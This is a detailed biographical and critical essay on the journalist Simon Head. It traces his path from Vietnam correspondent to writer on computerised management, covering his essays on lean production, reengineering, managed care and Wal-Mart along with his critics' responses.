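# Simon Head: a career writing about economics, technology and work

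## Foreign correspondent and early contributor to the New York Review, 1967 to the early 1990s

Simon Head is a British journalist and author who writes about economics, technology and work. He made his name with two books, *The New Ruthless Economy* and *Mindless*, which attack the way large organisations use computers to direct and monitor their employees. He came to that subject late, after reporting from Vietnam in the 1960s and working as a correspondent in South East Asia and the United States. He has contributed to The New York Review of Books since 1973 and directs the programs of its foundation, which organises conferences. He has also held fellowships at Oxford and New York University. He divides his time between Oxford and New York, according to *Simon Head*, his publisher Hachette Book Group's page about him. That page doesn't mention his education, and neither does the short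 note from New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge, also titled *Simon Head*, or the longer biography from the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

### The Review and its editor

The New York Review of Books (the Review) prints long essays on politics, history, science and the arts, most of which start from one or more new books. Robert Silvers and Barbara Epstein edited it together from its start in 1963 until Epstein died in June 2006, and Silvers then edited it alone until his death in 2017. Silvers had worked at *The Paris Review*, a literary magazine, and at *Harper's* before joining the Review.

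More than seventy writers described working for Silvers in reminiscences that the Review published in spring 2017 (Applebaum, de Bellaigue and colleagues, 2017). The novelist J. M. Coetzee received parcels of books with a brief note on the approach Silvers thought might work, and found him quick to spot faulty logic and slack prose. The journalist Thomas Powers expected three or four telephone conversations for every piece. The critic Sarah Boxer got galleys back with new questions, and some of her pieces never ran. Silvers also took chances on unknown writers. In 1973, the year Head first appeared in the Review, he accepted an unsolicited essay, "Animal Liberation", from Peter Singer, then a young and obscure philosopher, and put up with the ridicule that followed.

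### Vietnam and later postings

Head learned of Silvers through Mary McCarthy, the American novelist and critic, who wrote for him. In his contribution to Applebaum and colleagues, Head recalled that the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, a Hong Kong news magazine unrelated to the New York Review, sent him to Vietnam in the winter of 1967. Visiting correspondents there got a minder, who set up their first interviews. When Head arrived for his, he found McCarthy, also new to Saigon, with the same minder and the same list of appointments. Silvers had sent her at the New York Review's expense, which was a large outlay for the magazine at the time.

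As Head and McCarthy went from one American office building to the next, she answered his questions about the war, the Review, and what the officials they had just heard were really telling them. He thought her generous "to the point of saintliness". He wrote that she gave him "a vision of what the best kind of reporting could be like", which he credited to Silvers as much as to her.

Head remembered the officials as belonging to CORDS, short for Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support. President Lyndon Johnson created it on 9 May 1967 to run American "pacification", the effort to win the South Vietnamese countryside away from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Until then the State Department, the CIA, the aid agency and the military had each run their own pacification projects. Johnson put the whole effort under the military command, with a civilian, Robert Komer, running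 it as a deputy to the commanding general. CORDS started with 4,980 staff and had 8,327 six months later. Its work included village development, training for local militias and the Phoenix Program, which aimed to identify and capture or kill the Viet Cong's political organisers. Head called CORDS "the New Deal parachuted into East Asia", after Franklin Roosevelt's public programmes of the 1930s. He also called it a civilian army, which is only partly right, since about 85 percent of its personnel were military.

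Head's recollection does not quite fit the dates. According to McCarthy's first report from Vietnam in The New York Review of Books, she arrived early in February 1967, three months before CORDS existed. A short-lived forerunner, the Office of Civil Operations, then ran the civilian side of pacification. She also put American troops at 400,000, while Head remembered more than 500,000. If both had just reached Saigon, they presumably met in February, and Head, writing fifty years later, used the name the programme took on in May. Such an ordinary slip of memory is no reason to doubt that they met.

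McCarthy's report also gives a fair idea of what such interviews were like, though it is not known which of them Head attended. One official rubbed his hands with pleasure as he showed her a chart of the aid programme and explained that it had first been organised vertically and was now organised horizontally. McCarthy could see no logic in the chart and wondered why Youth Affairs came under Urban Development. At another briefing she heard that the number of foreign medical staff treating Vietnamese patients had risen from 180 to 700 in a year. The briefer did not mention that the number of American troops had risen from 60,000 to 400,000 over the same period, which had obviously affected how many civilians needed treatment. Officials also told her about a campaign to teach children dental hygiene by handing out toothbrushes. When she asked a Filipino major in the field about it, he laughed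 and said the children played with the toothbrushes. She usually recorded the official account and then added what the official had left out.

Not everyone admired Mary McCarthy's Vietnam writing as Head did. An essay in Boston Review (2026) revisits the old dispute about it. James Fallows, later a White House speechwriter, complained in 1974 of the damage done by "a novelist with insufficient care for the facts". The columnist Murray Kempton thought the subject needed a novelist's eye, and said she had covered the war as if it were a failed marriage. Her worst lapse came on a later trip to Hanoi, where she met a captured American officer, Robinson Risner, and found him servile. His captors had tortured him. Even Fallows conceded that she could hardly have known, but according to Boston Review she showed little curiosity about the facts. Head discussed none of this in 2017, when he praised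 her for combining the skills of the reporter, the scholar, the public intellectual and the novelist, and above all for her moral sense.

In his 2017 recollection, Head credited McCarthy with showing him a standard for reporting. He did not mention management or connect his later books to those offices, where experts with charts explained a reorganisation.

Head then seems to have held two more postings. INET lists him as a correspondent for the *Financial Times* in South East Asia and for the *New Statesman*, a left-wing British weekly, in the United States. It gives no dates, so the Asian posting may have come before or after his first essay in the Review. An ordinary web search does not find his articles for either publication or for the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, and any that survive are probably in newspaper archives.

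### "Story Without End"

The New York Review of Books' list of Simon Head's pieces begins with "Story Without End", in the issue of August 9, 1973. Head was reviewing two books. The first was *For Reasons of State*, published six weeks earlier, by Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist and opponent of the Vietnam War. The second, which Chomsky had edited with the historian Howard Zinn, was a volume of critical essays on the Pentagon Papers, the secret Defense Department history of American policy in Vietnam that leaked in 1971. Head wrote only about the war, although *For Reasons of State* also has essays on academia, language, anarchism and the psychologist B. F. Skinner, according to Kirkus Reviews.

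At that point the war was supposed to be ending. The Paris agreements of January 1973 had provided for a cease-fire and the departure of the last American troops, and Congress had just voted to stop the bombing. In The New York Review of Books, Head discussed at length and rejected the comparison that Richard Nixon's more sophisticated supporters drew between him and Charles de Gaulle, who had concluded that France could not win in Algeria and had withdrawn by stages. De Gaulle had actually left, but Nixon, in Head's view, had withdrawn the soldiers while keeping the aim of making President Nguyen Van Thieu's government in Saigon supreme over all its opponents, communist or not. The ban on bombing did not change that aim. Head wrote that Thieu's regime was "merely a creation of American power", more cut off from its own people than even the client governments in Taiwan and South Korea.

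He also explained why so many Americans had failed to see this. Under Johnson, the purpose of the war was clear to anyone from the way he fought it. Nixon sent mixed signals. He invaded Cambodia and mined Haiphong harbour, but he also brought troops home, made peace with China and sent his adviser Henry Kissinger abroad to negotiate. Many Americans in the middle could not make up their minds, and whenever an escalation alarmed them, Nixon could calm them with another troop withdrawal or diplomatic trip.

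Head thought the most valuable part of Chomsky's book was its explanation of why the United States had to win, and he adopted that explanation in two parts. The first was psychological. American leaders had come to regard losing as an evil in itself, and Head paired this point with remarks in which Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon gave more weight to humiliation than to any particular interest. He concluded that if American honour was at stake, withdrawing and handing the fighting over to the South Vietnamese could not end the commitment, because their defeat would still be an American one.

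The two men partly disagreed in the second part, which concerns strategy. The US government had justified the war with the domino theory, the claim that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow. Chomsky had worked through the Pentagon Papers and found that the supposed aggressor changed from year to year, from the Soviet Union and China together, to China, to North Vietnam acting for China. He concluded that the talk of invasion was propaganda. In his reading, officials really feared that the governments they backed in Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines were so weak and corrupt that local movements would bring them down without outside help.

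Head accepted this as an account of 1973 but not of the 1950s. He argued that some of the Eisenhower administration's more foolish policies make sense only if its fear of China was real, however unwarranted. The administration organised the South Vietnamese, Thai and Laotian armies on conventional lines, to meet an invasion. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, attached enormous importance to SEATO, an alliance of great powers modelled on NATO. When left-wing and neutralist troops marched on the Laotian capital in the crisis of 1960–61, Washington treated them as the possible vanguard of a communist advance that would cut the region in two. A government that privately expected trouble only from local guerrillas would have had little reason to do most of this.

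For the same reason, Head thought Chomsky had oversimplified by treating Japan as the main American motive throughout the 1950s. Chomsky held that the United States wanted above all to keep South East Asia's food, raw materials and markets open to Japan, so that Japan would not turn to the communist bloc for them. Head agreed that this worry had some influence, but he gave equal weight to the military worry that a communist success in Asia would invite a Soviet move in Berlin or the Middle East.

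Head's objection is a good one because he judges what officials believed by what they built and paid for, rather than by their speeches. But it is not conclusive. An army tends to train its allies to resemble itself, whatever enemy it expects, so the conventional divisions are weaker evidence than the alarm over Laos. The objection also does not weaken Chomsky's case about Nixon, which Head wanted to keep.

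Head went a little further than Chomsky in discussing the present. According to Kirkus Reviews, one of Chomsky's general arguments was that the domino theory held some truth, because an independent, nationalist path of development in Vietnam would appeal to other countries and so threaten American interests. Head gave at least as much weight to the rulers of those countries. He wrote that American policy had always rested on the assumption that if the United States left Indochina without a victory, Thailand's government would decide that the American guarantee was useless and come to terms with Hanoi and Peking. Another gloomy forecast was that Malaysia's large Chinese population would grow less willing to tolerate the Malay monopoly of political power, the Malays would respond with repression, and a guerrilla war like that of the 1950s would start again and unsettle Indonesia and the Philippines.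 Head supposed for the sake of argument that some of this came true, and asked, "So what?" He thought a Thai change of sides would be sensible and a change in Malaysian politics no bad thing.

Chomsky had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that great empires had torn themselves apart by insisting on winning local wars. He regarded the war effort as irrational even by the usual standards of empire. Head agreed, and added that Nixon and Kissinger did not think that way. They had spent their careers in the cold war and still believed that weakness in one place would tempt the Soviet Union and China to probe in another, so they thought Laos had to be held for the same reason as Germany.

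That policy cost a great deal of money, and Head ends the essay by asking whether it could survive the Watergate scandal, which was then threatening Nixon's presidency. He thought Congress was now better placed to cut the funds but doubted that it would. He underestimated the scandal. Nixon left office on August 9, 1974, exactly a year after the issue's date, and North Vietnam won the war in 1975. Head had written that Vietnam might still be America's moral testing ground in ten or twenty years if men of Nixon's outlook stayed in power.

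The essay has surprisingly little reporting for the work of a former Vietnam correspondent. It has no scenes or interviews, and little of what Head had admired in McCarthy apart from the anger. He argues from documents, speeches and the logic of policy. The New Press prints the essay's last lines as praise on its page for a reissue of Chomsky's *For Reasons of State*, crediting them only to the Review. Head had written that readers hoping for action from Congress would find little comfort in "Chomsky's remarkable book", but the version on the publisher's page lacks the word "remarkable".

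After this, there is no dated record of Head's work for more than twenty years. The New York Review of Books lists no pieces by him between August 1973 and December 2004, but the list omits his 1996 essay on the economy, so it may be missing others. INET has no dated entry between 1973 and 1997. The *New Statesman* posting may belong to these years, and so may some or all of his time with the *Financial Times*. The 1996 essay is the first documented sign of his turn from foreign policy to economics, but when and why he made that change are undocumented.

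## How Head came to write about technology and work, 1996 to 2004

Head's next known essay in the Review after the one on Vietnam was "The New, Ruthless Economy", published on February 29, 1996. Its subject is a puzzle about American pay. The economy had been recovering since 1991, companies were spending heavily on computers, and output per worker was rising twice as fast as in the 1970s and 1980s. The Clinton administration, like many economists, expected higher productivity to bring higher wages.

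In The New York Review of Books, Head focused on what official statistics call "production and non-supervisory workers", who make up about four in five working Americans and exclude senior executives, managers and technical staff. After inflation, their average weekly earnings fell by 18 percent between 1973 and 1995, from $315 to $258. Their hourly earnings fell by 12 percent, while output per worker in the private sector rose by 25 percent. In the last five of those years, productivity rose by 10.3 percent and hourly pay stayed flat. Head wrote that this was the first postwar recovery in which most workers' real wages had not risen.

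He blamed a new kind of mass production that relied on information technology and had spread through both factories and offices.

### Lean production

The factory version was lean production, a way of manufacturing developed in Japan that cuts stocks, waste and idle time and standardises each task. Engineers design products that are easy to assemble, suppliers deliver parts just before the line needs them, and workers move between jobs instead of specialising. Head relied mainly on a 1993 study of American, Japanese and German industry by the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. He was startled by its finding that Japanese companies needed less skilled labour on the shop floor as they became more productive. McKinsey approved of this and criticised German firms for depending on highly trained craftsmen. Head, looking at it from the workers' side, argued that a company that can do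 without whole categories of skilled labour is unlikely to pass the savings on to the less skilled people who remain.

He had also visited the European plants of Nissan and Honda, where he asked personnel managers how much weight they gave to shop-floor applicants' qualifications. Both answered "very little". They wanted dexterity, enthusiasm and an ability to fit into the team. In one test, applicants matched nuts and screws from a pile as fast as possible.

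Simpler work was also easier to send to outside suppliers, which competed on price and were mostly non-union in the United States. The United Auto Workers represented two thirds of the hourly workers who made American car components in the late 1970s, and a quarter by the time Head wrote. Low-wage employees rose from 17 percent of the car industry's workforce in 1975 to 40 percent in 1990.

A year later, in its issue of April 10, 1997, The New York Review of Books printed a much more favorable account of lean production. The article, which borrowed Head's phrase "new, ruthless economy", described NUMMI, a California car plant run jointly by General Motors and Toyota. Most of its workers came from a notoriously bad General Motors factory on the same site. NUMMI gave them 250 hours of training in their first six months, compared with fewer than 50 at a typical plant, and its productivity was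 soon nearly twice the old factory's best. The share of workers who called themselves satisfied rose from 65 percent in 1985 to 90 percent in 1991.

Head's example of a hiring test with nuts and screws doesn't contradict this, since such a test measures only what recruits can do when they apply. But NUMMI is evidence against his suggestion that lean production needs few skills. It is weaker evidence against his argument about power, because the union there had a formal consulting role on the pace of work, and the company had promised to cut managers' pay before laying anyone off.

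### Reengineering

More than 80 percent of Americans worked in services, where Head found a rough equivalent in reengineering, the 1990s practice of redesigning office and service work around computer systems. Its best-known promoters were the consultants Michael Hammer and James Champy, whose *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993) sold nearly two million copies. Head took his main example from their book.

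IBM Credit, an IBM subsidiary, lent money to customers buying IBM products. One department logged each application, another added special conditions for particular clients, and a third set the interest rate. A fourth put everything into a "quote letter" for the salesman and his customer. Applications moved slowly between departments. The reengineers replaced all this with a single employee, the "deal structurer", who used a computer terminal to handle each application from its arrival to the finished letter. Software answered nearly all the questions that came up, and a small team of specialists handled the few unusual cases. Hammer and Champy reported that productivity rose a hundredfold.

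The software now contained much of the specialists' knowledge, so a deal structurer could have less skill and education than the people he replaced. Changing a job so that it needs less of the worker's own knowledge and judgement is called deskilling. An executive at Manpower, a temporary staffing agency, told Head that basic computer training took only two months.

The example is clear but not neutral, since Hammer and Champy made their living from reengineering. Head also took from Hammer the survey result that 75 to 80 percent of America's largest companies had begun to reengineer. Although the essay is about wages, Head doesn't say what a deal structurer earned.

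Head thought that who gained was decided by a few technical experts and top executives, whose pay increasingly depended on the share price, and not by the software alone. Service industries had hardly any unions, so employees bargained alone, usually in private. Head quoted Hammer's advice that "slapping people's wrists instead of breaking their legs" was a sign of weakness.

For the same reason, he doubted that job training, President Clinton's favoured remedy, would restore middle-class wages. He preferred laws that gave workers more say, through stronger protection for union organising and strikers, and through elected works councils on the German model. Management would need the councils' agreement before it reengineered. He also supported Senator Bill Bradley's proposal that employers should pay for long-serving staff's medical insurance for up to a year after dismissing them. Davenport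 (1996) concluded in *Reengineering (NYRB article)*, a summary for an academic mailing list, that Head could not suggest much of a solution. That is unfair, because his proposals were specific, though none of them would have brought back the specialists' jobs at IBM Credit.

### The Century Foundation

Head gives no personal reason in the essay for taking up this subject. He came closest to giving one in a 2014 interview with the Bloomberg journalist Manuela Hoelterhoff, when he said that new technologies were moving much faster than "the ability of broader civic society to understand them", whereas in the age of the assembly line people could see pictures of what was happening. He had made a similar point at the end of the 1996 essay, where he wrote that the causes of winning and losing were less well understood than in the 1930s. These remarks explain why he thought the subject mattered,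 but not how he came across it.

Head's *The New Ruthless Economy*, published in 2003, draws on ten years of visits to American workplaces, from medical offices to machine tool plants, according to the publisher's description. If that figure is exact, he must have started around 1993, three years before he published the 1996 essay and four years before he joined the Century Foundation, a policy research institute in New York. The foundation evidently supported an interest he already had. INET lists him as a research fellow there from 1997 to 2003. He directed its Project on Technology and the Workplace, though the project's dates and staff size are not on record.

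Oxford University Press published Head's *The New Ruthless Economy* in hardback on 6 November 2003. The paperback followed in April 2005, which is probably why some biographies date the book to 2005.

### The New Ruthless Economy

In the book, Head gave his argument a longer history, starting with scientific management, the early twentieth-century practice of splitting work into small, timed tasks designed by managers and engineers. The fullest summary is *Working in the digital age*, Horst Brand's 2005 review in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded the practice, timed workers' movements to find the "one best way" of doing each job. Henry Ford's engineers then designed machines that needed hardly any skill to operate, and a moving line that set the pace of work.

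William Leffingwell, an admirer of Taylor, applied Taylor's method to office work and published a book about it in 1925. At mail-order firms, he cut the motions needed to open a letter from 13 to 6 and doubled output to 200 letters an hour. But offices had no moving assembly line, and supervisors could not easily time telephone calls or filing. Head argued that networked computers removed this obstacle because the software that passed work along could also measure it.

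IBM Credit fits this history awkwardly, because the reengineers gave one person the whole of a job that had been divided, whereas Taylor divided jobs into pieces. Head was aware of the difference. In the book's opening pages, which the sociologist Mark Carrigan reproduced in his blog post *the digitally-facilitated intensification of work* (2015), Head wrote that the new systems "join together" business processes as well as simplifying them. He traced their standardisation, measurement and control to the assembly line. His comparison works if the main feature of scientific management was that it took judgement away from the worker, but much less well if it was the division of labour.

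In the same pages, Head follows reengineering into the late 1990s, when it grew into enterprise resource planning, software meant to run all of a company's processes as one system. He admitted that these systems were hard to get working, and compared them to the absurd contraptions of the cartoonist Rube Goldberg.

Head then extended his argument to wages. He said that software simplifies jobs and monitors the people doing them, so experience counts for less and workers become easier to replace. Repeated reorganisation makes workers more insecure, which leaves them with little bargaining power, so employers can keep the gains from higher productivity.

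Call centres suited this argument best. Agents read from an on-screen script while software recorded the length of each call, the number of calls and visits to the bathroom. Head called the agents "one of the first proletariats of the digital age". The Nation's *Big Brother’s Corporate Cousin* described similar monitoring at the brokerage firm Charles Schwab, where screens above the desks ranked thirty technicians minute by minute.

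Some researchers disputed accounts of this kind. Peter Bain and Phil Taylor complained in 2000 that writers on call centres mistook the software's supposed monitoring powers for real managerial control, in a passage reproduced in the online bibliography For Work / Against Work. Head's findings partly support them. Customers kept asking questions that the scripts did not cover, and staff under heavy pressure to follow the rules left in large numbers. Companies that trained their agents thoroughly kept them longer and did better. These findings suggest that managers chose the harsh regime, sometimes mistakenly, rather than adopting it because the computers required it.

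### Managed care

Medicine was a harder test, because a doctor's work depends so much on judgement. Head found the language of reengineering throughout the manuals of managed care organisations, the American companies that provide health insurance and control the cost of treatment.

Control could begin on the telephone, where a clerk asked the patient a list of questions and looked up the symptoms in the software. Brand cites Head's example of a large Californian organisation that paid clerks a bonus for keeping appointments below 35 percent or the average call under three minutes and 45 seconds. Patients who got an appointment saw a hurried doctor, though accounts differ on how hurried. Brand gives thirty patients a day as the norm in the 1990s. The political scientist Andrew Hacker, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books on February 12, 2004, wrote that doctors often saw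 more than seventy, for eight minutes each. That would take over nine hours without a break, so he was presumably describing the worst cases.

The doctor did not make the final decision on treatment either. He described the symptoms by telephone to the organisation's medical director, who put the patient into a category and told the doctor what he could and could not do. The categories came from databanks of earlier cases, and similar rules set the length of a hospital stay. Hacker cited the book's figures showing that the United States had one health administrator for every four physicians in 1980 and one for every physician by 2001.

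Yet Head also reported that much of this had met resistance. Patients complained, doctors fought it, and some states passed laws to limit the organisations' control. He argued that medicine does not produce rules clear enough to replace a doctor's judgement. At one point he even wrote that the industrialisation of medicine had failed, and Brand reasonably found him unclear on this. Brand guessed that poorer patients would get the standardised treatment while richer ones would go on seeing a doctor who had time for them.

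### The reviews

Brand otherwise admired the book. He thought its power and originality lay in linking office computers to a much older industrial culture, and that it "greatly contributes to an understanding of today's reengineered workplace".

Winston Fletcher, a visiting professor of marketing, gave the book a more mixed review in Times Higher Education's *So, who is hitting your keys?* (2004). He called it a polemic whose bias detracted from "an otherwise acute analysis". He agreed that software gave many service employees no latitude, but he thought Head had tried too hard to tell a journalist's story with heroes and villains. Fletcher argued that inequality had other causes, including cheap immigrant labour, executives who found their way around regulators, and the growing wealth of the professional classes. He also argued that economic progress needed cost-cutting and computers. He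 still concluded that it was "an uncommonly good book".

Hacker's review was wholly favourable, but it appeared in a magazine that Head wrote for. Hacker discussed *The New Ruthless Economy* together with two studies of layoffs and low pay, praised its "detailed and disturbing glimpses" of controlled work, and added examples from university teaching. He pointed out that Wal-Mart and McDonald's had created as many jobs as a dozen shrinking corporations had lost, though many of the new jobs paid about a third as much. Head wrote about Wal-Mart himself in the Review that December.

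The sharpest criticism came from Clay Spinuzzi (2004), an academic who studies writing at work and reviewed the book on his blog. He accepted that many corporate practices descended from Taylor's, but thought Head had not asked why managers kept returning to them. Service companies had grown quickly, and their employees had to handle more kinds of documents and deal with more people outside the firm. Scientific management appealed to executives because it seemed to offer control over all this. Spinuzzi thought it fruitless to tell a worried chief executive to give workers more freedom with no assurance that the company would hold together. He was also not persuaded that the Democratic Party was best placed to help. His point about documents also challenges Head's diagnosis, since it implies that some service jobs were becoming more demanding.

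### Technology and unequal pay

Most economists who blamed technology for inequality proposed nearly the opposite mechanism to Head's, called skill-biased technical change. *Did Technology Wreck the American Middle Class?* (Work in Progress, 2013) defines it as computers raising the demand for workers with high-tech skills faster than the supply can grow, so those workers earn a premium. The natural remedy is more education. In Head's account, computers make most workers easier to replace, and the remedy is more bargaining power.

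Head accepted half of the economists' explanation. He wrote in 1996 that the people who designed software and reorganised companies would stay scarce and that their pay would keep rising, but he denied that the same was true of lower-level workers. As evidence, he noted that in the 1990s the United States had achieved fast productivity growth and added more than eight million jobs without any noticeable improvement in its high schools or vocational training. This suggests that a shortage of trained workers did not hold employers back, though it does not show that a worker would gain nothing from more education.

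Hacker's article contains good evidence for each side. In 1980 men with college degrees earned $1,690 for every $1,000 that men with only a high school education earned, and by 2001 the figure was $2,243. The economists' theory explains that rise more easily than Head's does. But half the employees in call centres serving large companies had degrees, and they still did the kind of work Head described.

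Timing is a problem for both explanations. According to *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Economics Institute paper, most of the growth in inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, too early for computers to be the main cause. Head dated the reengineering boom to the 1990s, but by his own figures hourly pay was flat from 1990 to 1995, so the whole 12 percent fall came before 1990.

He could fairly reply that the gap between pay and productivity is what needs explaining. By his figures, it widened by about one and a half percentage points a year before 1990 and about two afterwards, which is faster but not a sharp change. The gap is also a safer measure than pay alone because it depends less on how inflation is measured. The Review's 1997 article noted that a government commission had just concluded that official statistics overstated inflation, and that by the commission's estimate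 hourly earnings had risen by 13 percent since 1973 instead of falling. But the same correction would also raise productivity, leaving much of the gap in place.

The decline of the unions fits these dates better than reengineering does. Unions represented more than 35 percent of private-sector workers in the early 1950s and about 11 percent by 1997. Head gave that decline a large part in his argument, and the evidence for its role is stronger than the evidence that information technology was the prime cause.

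## Oxford, New York University and the Review's foundation, 2004 to 2013

In the decade after he left the Century Foundation, Head had posts at Oxford and New York University, organised conferences for the Review's foundation and published three more essays in the Review, on Wal-Mart, office software and British universities. In each, he describes managers who used computers and measurement to get more out of people while giving them less say.

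### Posts at Oxford and New York

The Institute for New Economic Thinking lists Head as a senior and associate fellow at the Rothermere American Institute, Oxford University's centre for the study of the United States, from 2005 to 2011. It does not date the two titles separately, but he was an associate fellow in 2011, so the senior title probably came first. He is also a senior member of St Antony's, an Oxford graduate college that specialises in international relations and the study of particular regions, but there are no dates for that post.

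New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge brings academics together with journalists and others to work on public questions. The Institute for New Economic Thinking lists Head as a "Senior Fellow" there, while New York University's page lists him as a "Senior Research Fellow". Neither gives a starting date. He was there by January 2011, when the author's note to TFW's *A View of the Threat to British Universities* (2011), an Australian commentary on one of his essays, listed him as a "Scholar" of the institute.

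Fellowships of this kind usually offer a writer seminars, a library and colleagues rather than a teaching job. There is no record of what Head's fellowships involved, and his biographies mention no teaching at either university.

### The foundation's conferences

Head became vice president and director of programs at the Review's foundation. One of its larger events was a conference in memory of Tony Judt, the British historian of modern Europe, who had died in August 2010. The Review organised it with Sciences Po, the Remarque Institute at New York University and the Norwegian foundation Fritt Ord. The conference took place in Paris from 23 to 25 June 2011, according to the programme in Fritt Ord's *Tony Judt* (2011).

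Robert Silvers chaired the opening session of reminiscences and a later one on Palestine. The economist Thomas Piketty, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the sociologist Richard Sennett discussed the future of social democracy. Head chaired the last session, "The US and the World". Its speakers included Anne-Marie Slaughter, who had just left the State Department, and Bill Bradley, the former senator whose plan for dismissed workers' medical insurance Head had supported in 1996. Head and Denis Lacorne of Sciences Po also signed the programme's introduction, praising Judt for denouncing even the causes he loved when he thought they had betrayed themselves.

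The second event, on 22 and 23 June 2013, honoured three philosophers closely associated with Oxford: Isaiah Berlin, Stuart Hampshire and Bernard Williams. It took place at Wadham College, where Hampshire had been warden. Its title, "Philosophy as a Humanist Discipline", adapts that of a lecture by Williams, who thought philosophers should not model their subject on the natural sciences. The Institute for New Economic Thinking credits Head with organising the conference but does not list the speakers.

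Neither conference had much to do with management or computers. Head kept that subject for his essays.

### Wal-Mart

"Inside the Leviathan" appeared in the Review on December 16, 2004. Head began by observing that American capitalism had always had one corporation that dwarfed the rest. He argued that Wal-Mart now held the position General Motors had held at mid-century. The business press had nominated Microsoft in the 1990s, but it ranked only forty-sixth by size in 2004. The blog post *Wal-Mart facts* (2004) reproduces passages in which Head put Wal-Mart's 2003 revenue at $258 billion, or 2 percent of America's gross domestic product. Its 1.4 million employees outnumbered those of General Motors, Ford, General Electric and IBM combined.

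Head wanted to explain how Wal-Mart could be so productive and pay so badly. His evidence of its productivity was a 2001 report by McKinsey's research arm. According to *Wal-Mart innovation and productivity* (Freeman, Nakamura and colleagues, 2011), the report's main finding was that retailing accounted for a quarter of American productivity growth between 1995 and 2000, and Wal-Mart for almost a sixth of that quarter, or about 4 percent of the national total.

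Head reported that a Wal-Mart sales clerk earned an average of $8.50 an hour, or about $14,000 a year, which was $1,000 below the official poverty line for a family of three. Fewer than half of the employees could afford even the cheapest health cover the company offered. The annual figure implies a week of about 32 hours. At forty hours a week, a clerk would have earned about $17,700, which was above the poverty line.

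Head connected the two halves through managers' treatment of staff. He described deliberate understaffing, spying, arbitrary punishment and an obsession with "time theft". He argued that this treatment led even the best employees to think of themselves as poor performers, which helped keep wages and benefits low. Apart from McKinsey, he relied largely on the company's critics and opponents, including women who were suing it for sex discrimination and the journalist Barbara Ehrenreich, who had worked in one of its stores for her book *Nickel and Dimed*. Their accounts can establish that the practices existed but are less useful for judging how common the practices were across such a large company.

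He then cited an estimate by Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee that a Wal-Mart store with two hundred employees cost the federal government $420,000 a year in children's health care, tax credits, housing assistance and other help for the low-paid. That came to about $2.5 billion a year for all 1.2 million of the company's American employees. In Georgia, ten thousand children of Wal-Mart employees were in the state's health programme for needy children.

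Chuck Spinney, a former Pentagon analyst, admired the essay but thought Head had left out half of the story. In *Is the United States Wal-Marching Off the Cliff???* (Defense and the National Interest, 2004), he argued that Wal-Mart also put pressure on American suppliers until they moved production to China, which pushed factory workers into jobs like those at Wal-Mart. A reader who wrote to the New York Review of Books praised Head's account of the costs and suggested that the culture of the Ozarks, the hill country where Wal-Mart began, had influenced much more of the company than its attitude to women.

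### Low prices and low pay

Economists who defended Wal-Mart thought less of the essay. *Wal Mart* (2005), a post on the economist Michael Munger's blog, quotes it at length and rejects it. The post argues that a wage is a market price, which an employer can push down only if workers have very few other places to work, and that unskilled shop workers had plenty. It also argues that public help for the low-paid was a political choice and so not a cost of Wal-Mart's.

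The argument about public help is mostly right. A clerk who lost her job would probably need more assistance, so it is misleading to attribute the whole $2.5 billion to Wal-Mart. The argument about wages is less convincing. Head's evidence concerned the ways managers weakened their employees' bargaining position, and a market wage can still depend on that position.

A stronger objection was that Wal-Mart's low prices helped the poor. Jason Furman, an economist at New York University who had advised the Democrat John Kerry's presidential campaign, made this argument in 2005. The columnist Sebastian Mallaby repeated it, and the World Bank's *Big bad firms and the poor* quotes him. Mallaby wrote that Wal-Mart's discounts on food alone were worth at least $50 billion a year to American shoppers, twenty times the public cost that Head had reported. He added that the average Wal-Mart customer earned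 $35,000 a year, against $74,000 at Costco, and that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food.

Other economists disputed estimates of this kind. Global Insight, a consulting firm, calculated that Wal-Mart saved each household more than $2,300 a year, and Wal-Mart publicised the figure. *The Small-Mart Revolution* points out that the same study put the saving at $1,046 after allowing for lower wages. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group in Washington, called even the projected savings implausible, according to The American Prospect's *How Wal-Mart Shapes the World* (2012). They said Global Insight had credited Wal-Mart with lowering the prices of things it does not affect, such as most services. They also argued that Wal-Mart could raise pay out of its profits without raising prices. Furman replied that even modest raises would wipe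 out the profits or push up prices.

Head's essay came out a year before most of this, but his figures help to test Furman's answer. Paying all 1.2 million American employees a dollar an hour more, for the 32-hour week that Head's figures imply, would have cost Wal-Mart about $2 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its sales. It could surely have done that and kept its prices low. Head's own standard was higher. In 2007 he compared the $12.71 an hour that unionised Californian supermarkets paid with about $9 at Wal-Mart. Closing that gap would have cost over $7 billion, or nearly 3 percent of sales, which gives Furman's warning some force in a business with thin margins. The comparison is also unfair to Wal-Mart, because Head set wages in an expensive state against a national average and got the supermarket figure from the union.

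Wal-Mart's low prices benefited poorer people, probably by more than its low pay harmed its own staff if one simply adds up dollars. But that doesn't mean the low pay was necessary. Head also reported that Wal-Mart's employees were as much as 41 percent more productive than its competitors', which suggests that much of its price advantage came from efficiency.

By then Wal-Mart was answering its critics in public, though it did not name Head. In January 2005 it placed more than a hundred newspaper advertisements, as the Associated Press' *Wal-Mart launches drive to rebut criticism on worker pay* (2005) reported. Lee Scott, its chief executive, said it was a myth that the company paid badly and relied heavily on part-time workers.

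### Office work and medicine

Head returned to Wal-Mart at the start of "They're Micromanaging Your Every Move", published in The New York Review of Books on August 16, 2007, this time as a model for what was happening to office workers and professionals. Wal-Mart depended on what he called enterprise systems, the company-wide software he had described in *The New Ruthless Economy*. Electronic tags and sensors let a manager trace a delay to a single warehouse or team. Head accepted that this had brought enormous gains in the movement of goods, but he objected that companies had begun to run hospitals, schools and sales conversations in the same way, by reducing them to steps that a computer could track.

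He opened by writing that productivity growth exceeded real wage growth by 340 percent between 1995 and 2006, and by 779 percent between 2001 and 2006. These figures exaggerate the gap between productivity and pay. Head was comparing growth rates, so when wages barely change, even an ordinary rise in productivity produces a huge percentage. He also compared the output of all workers with the pay of production and non-supervisory workers alone.

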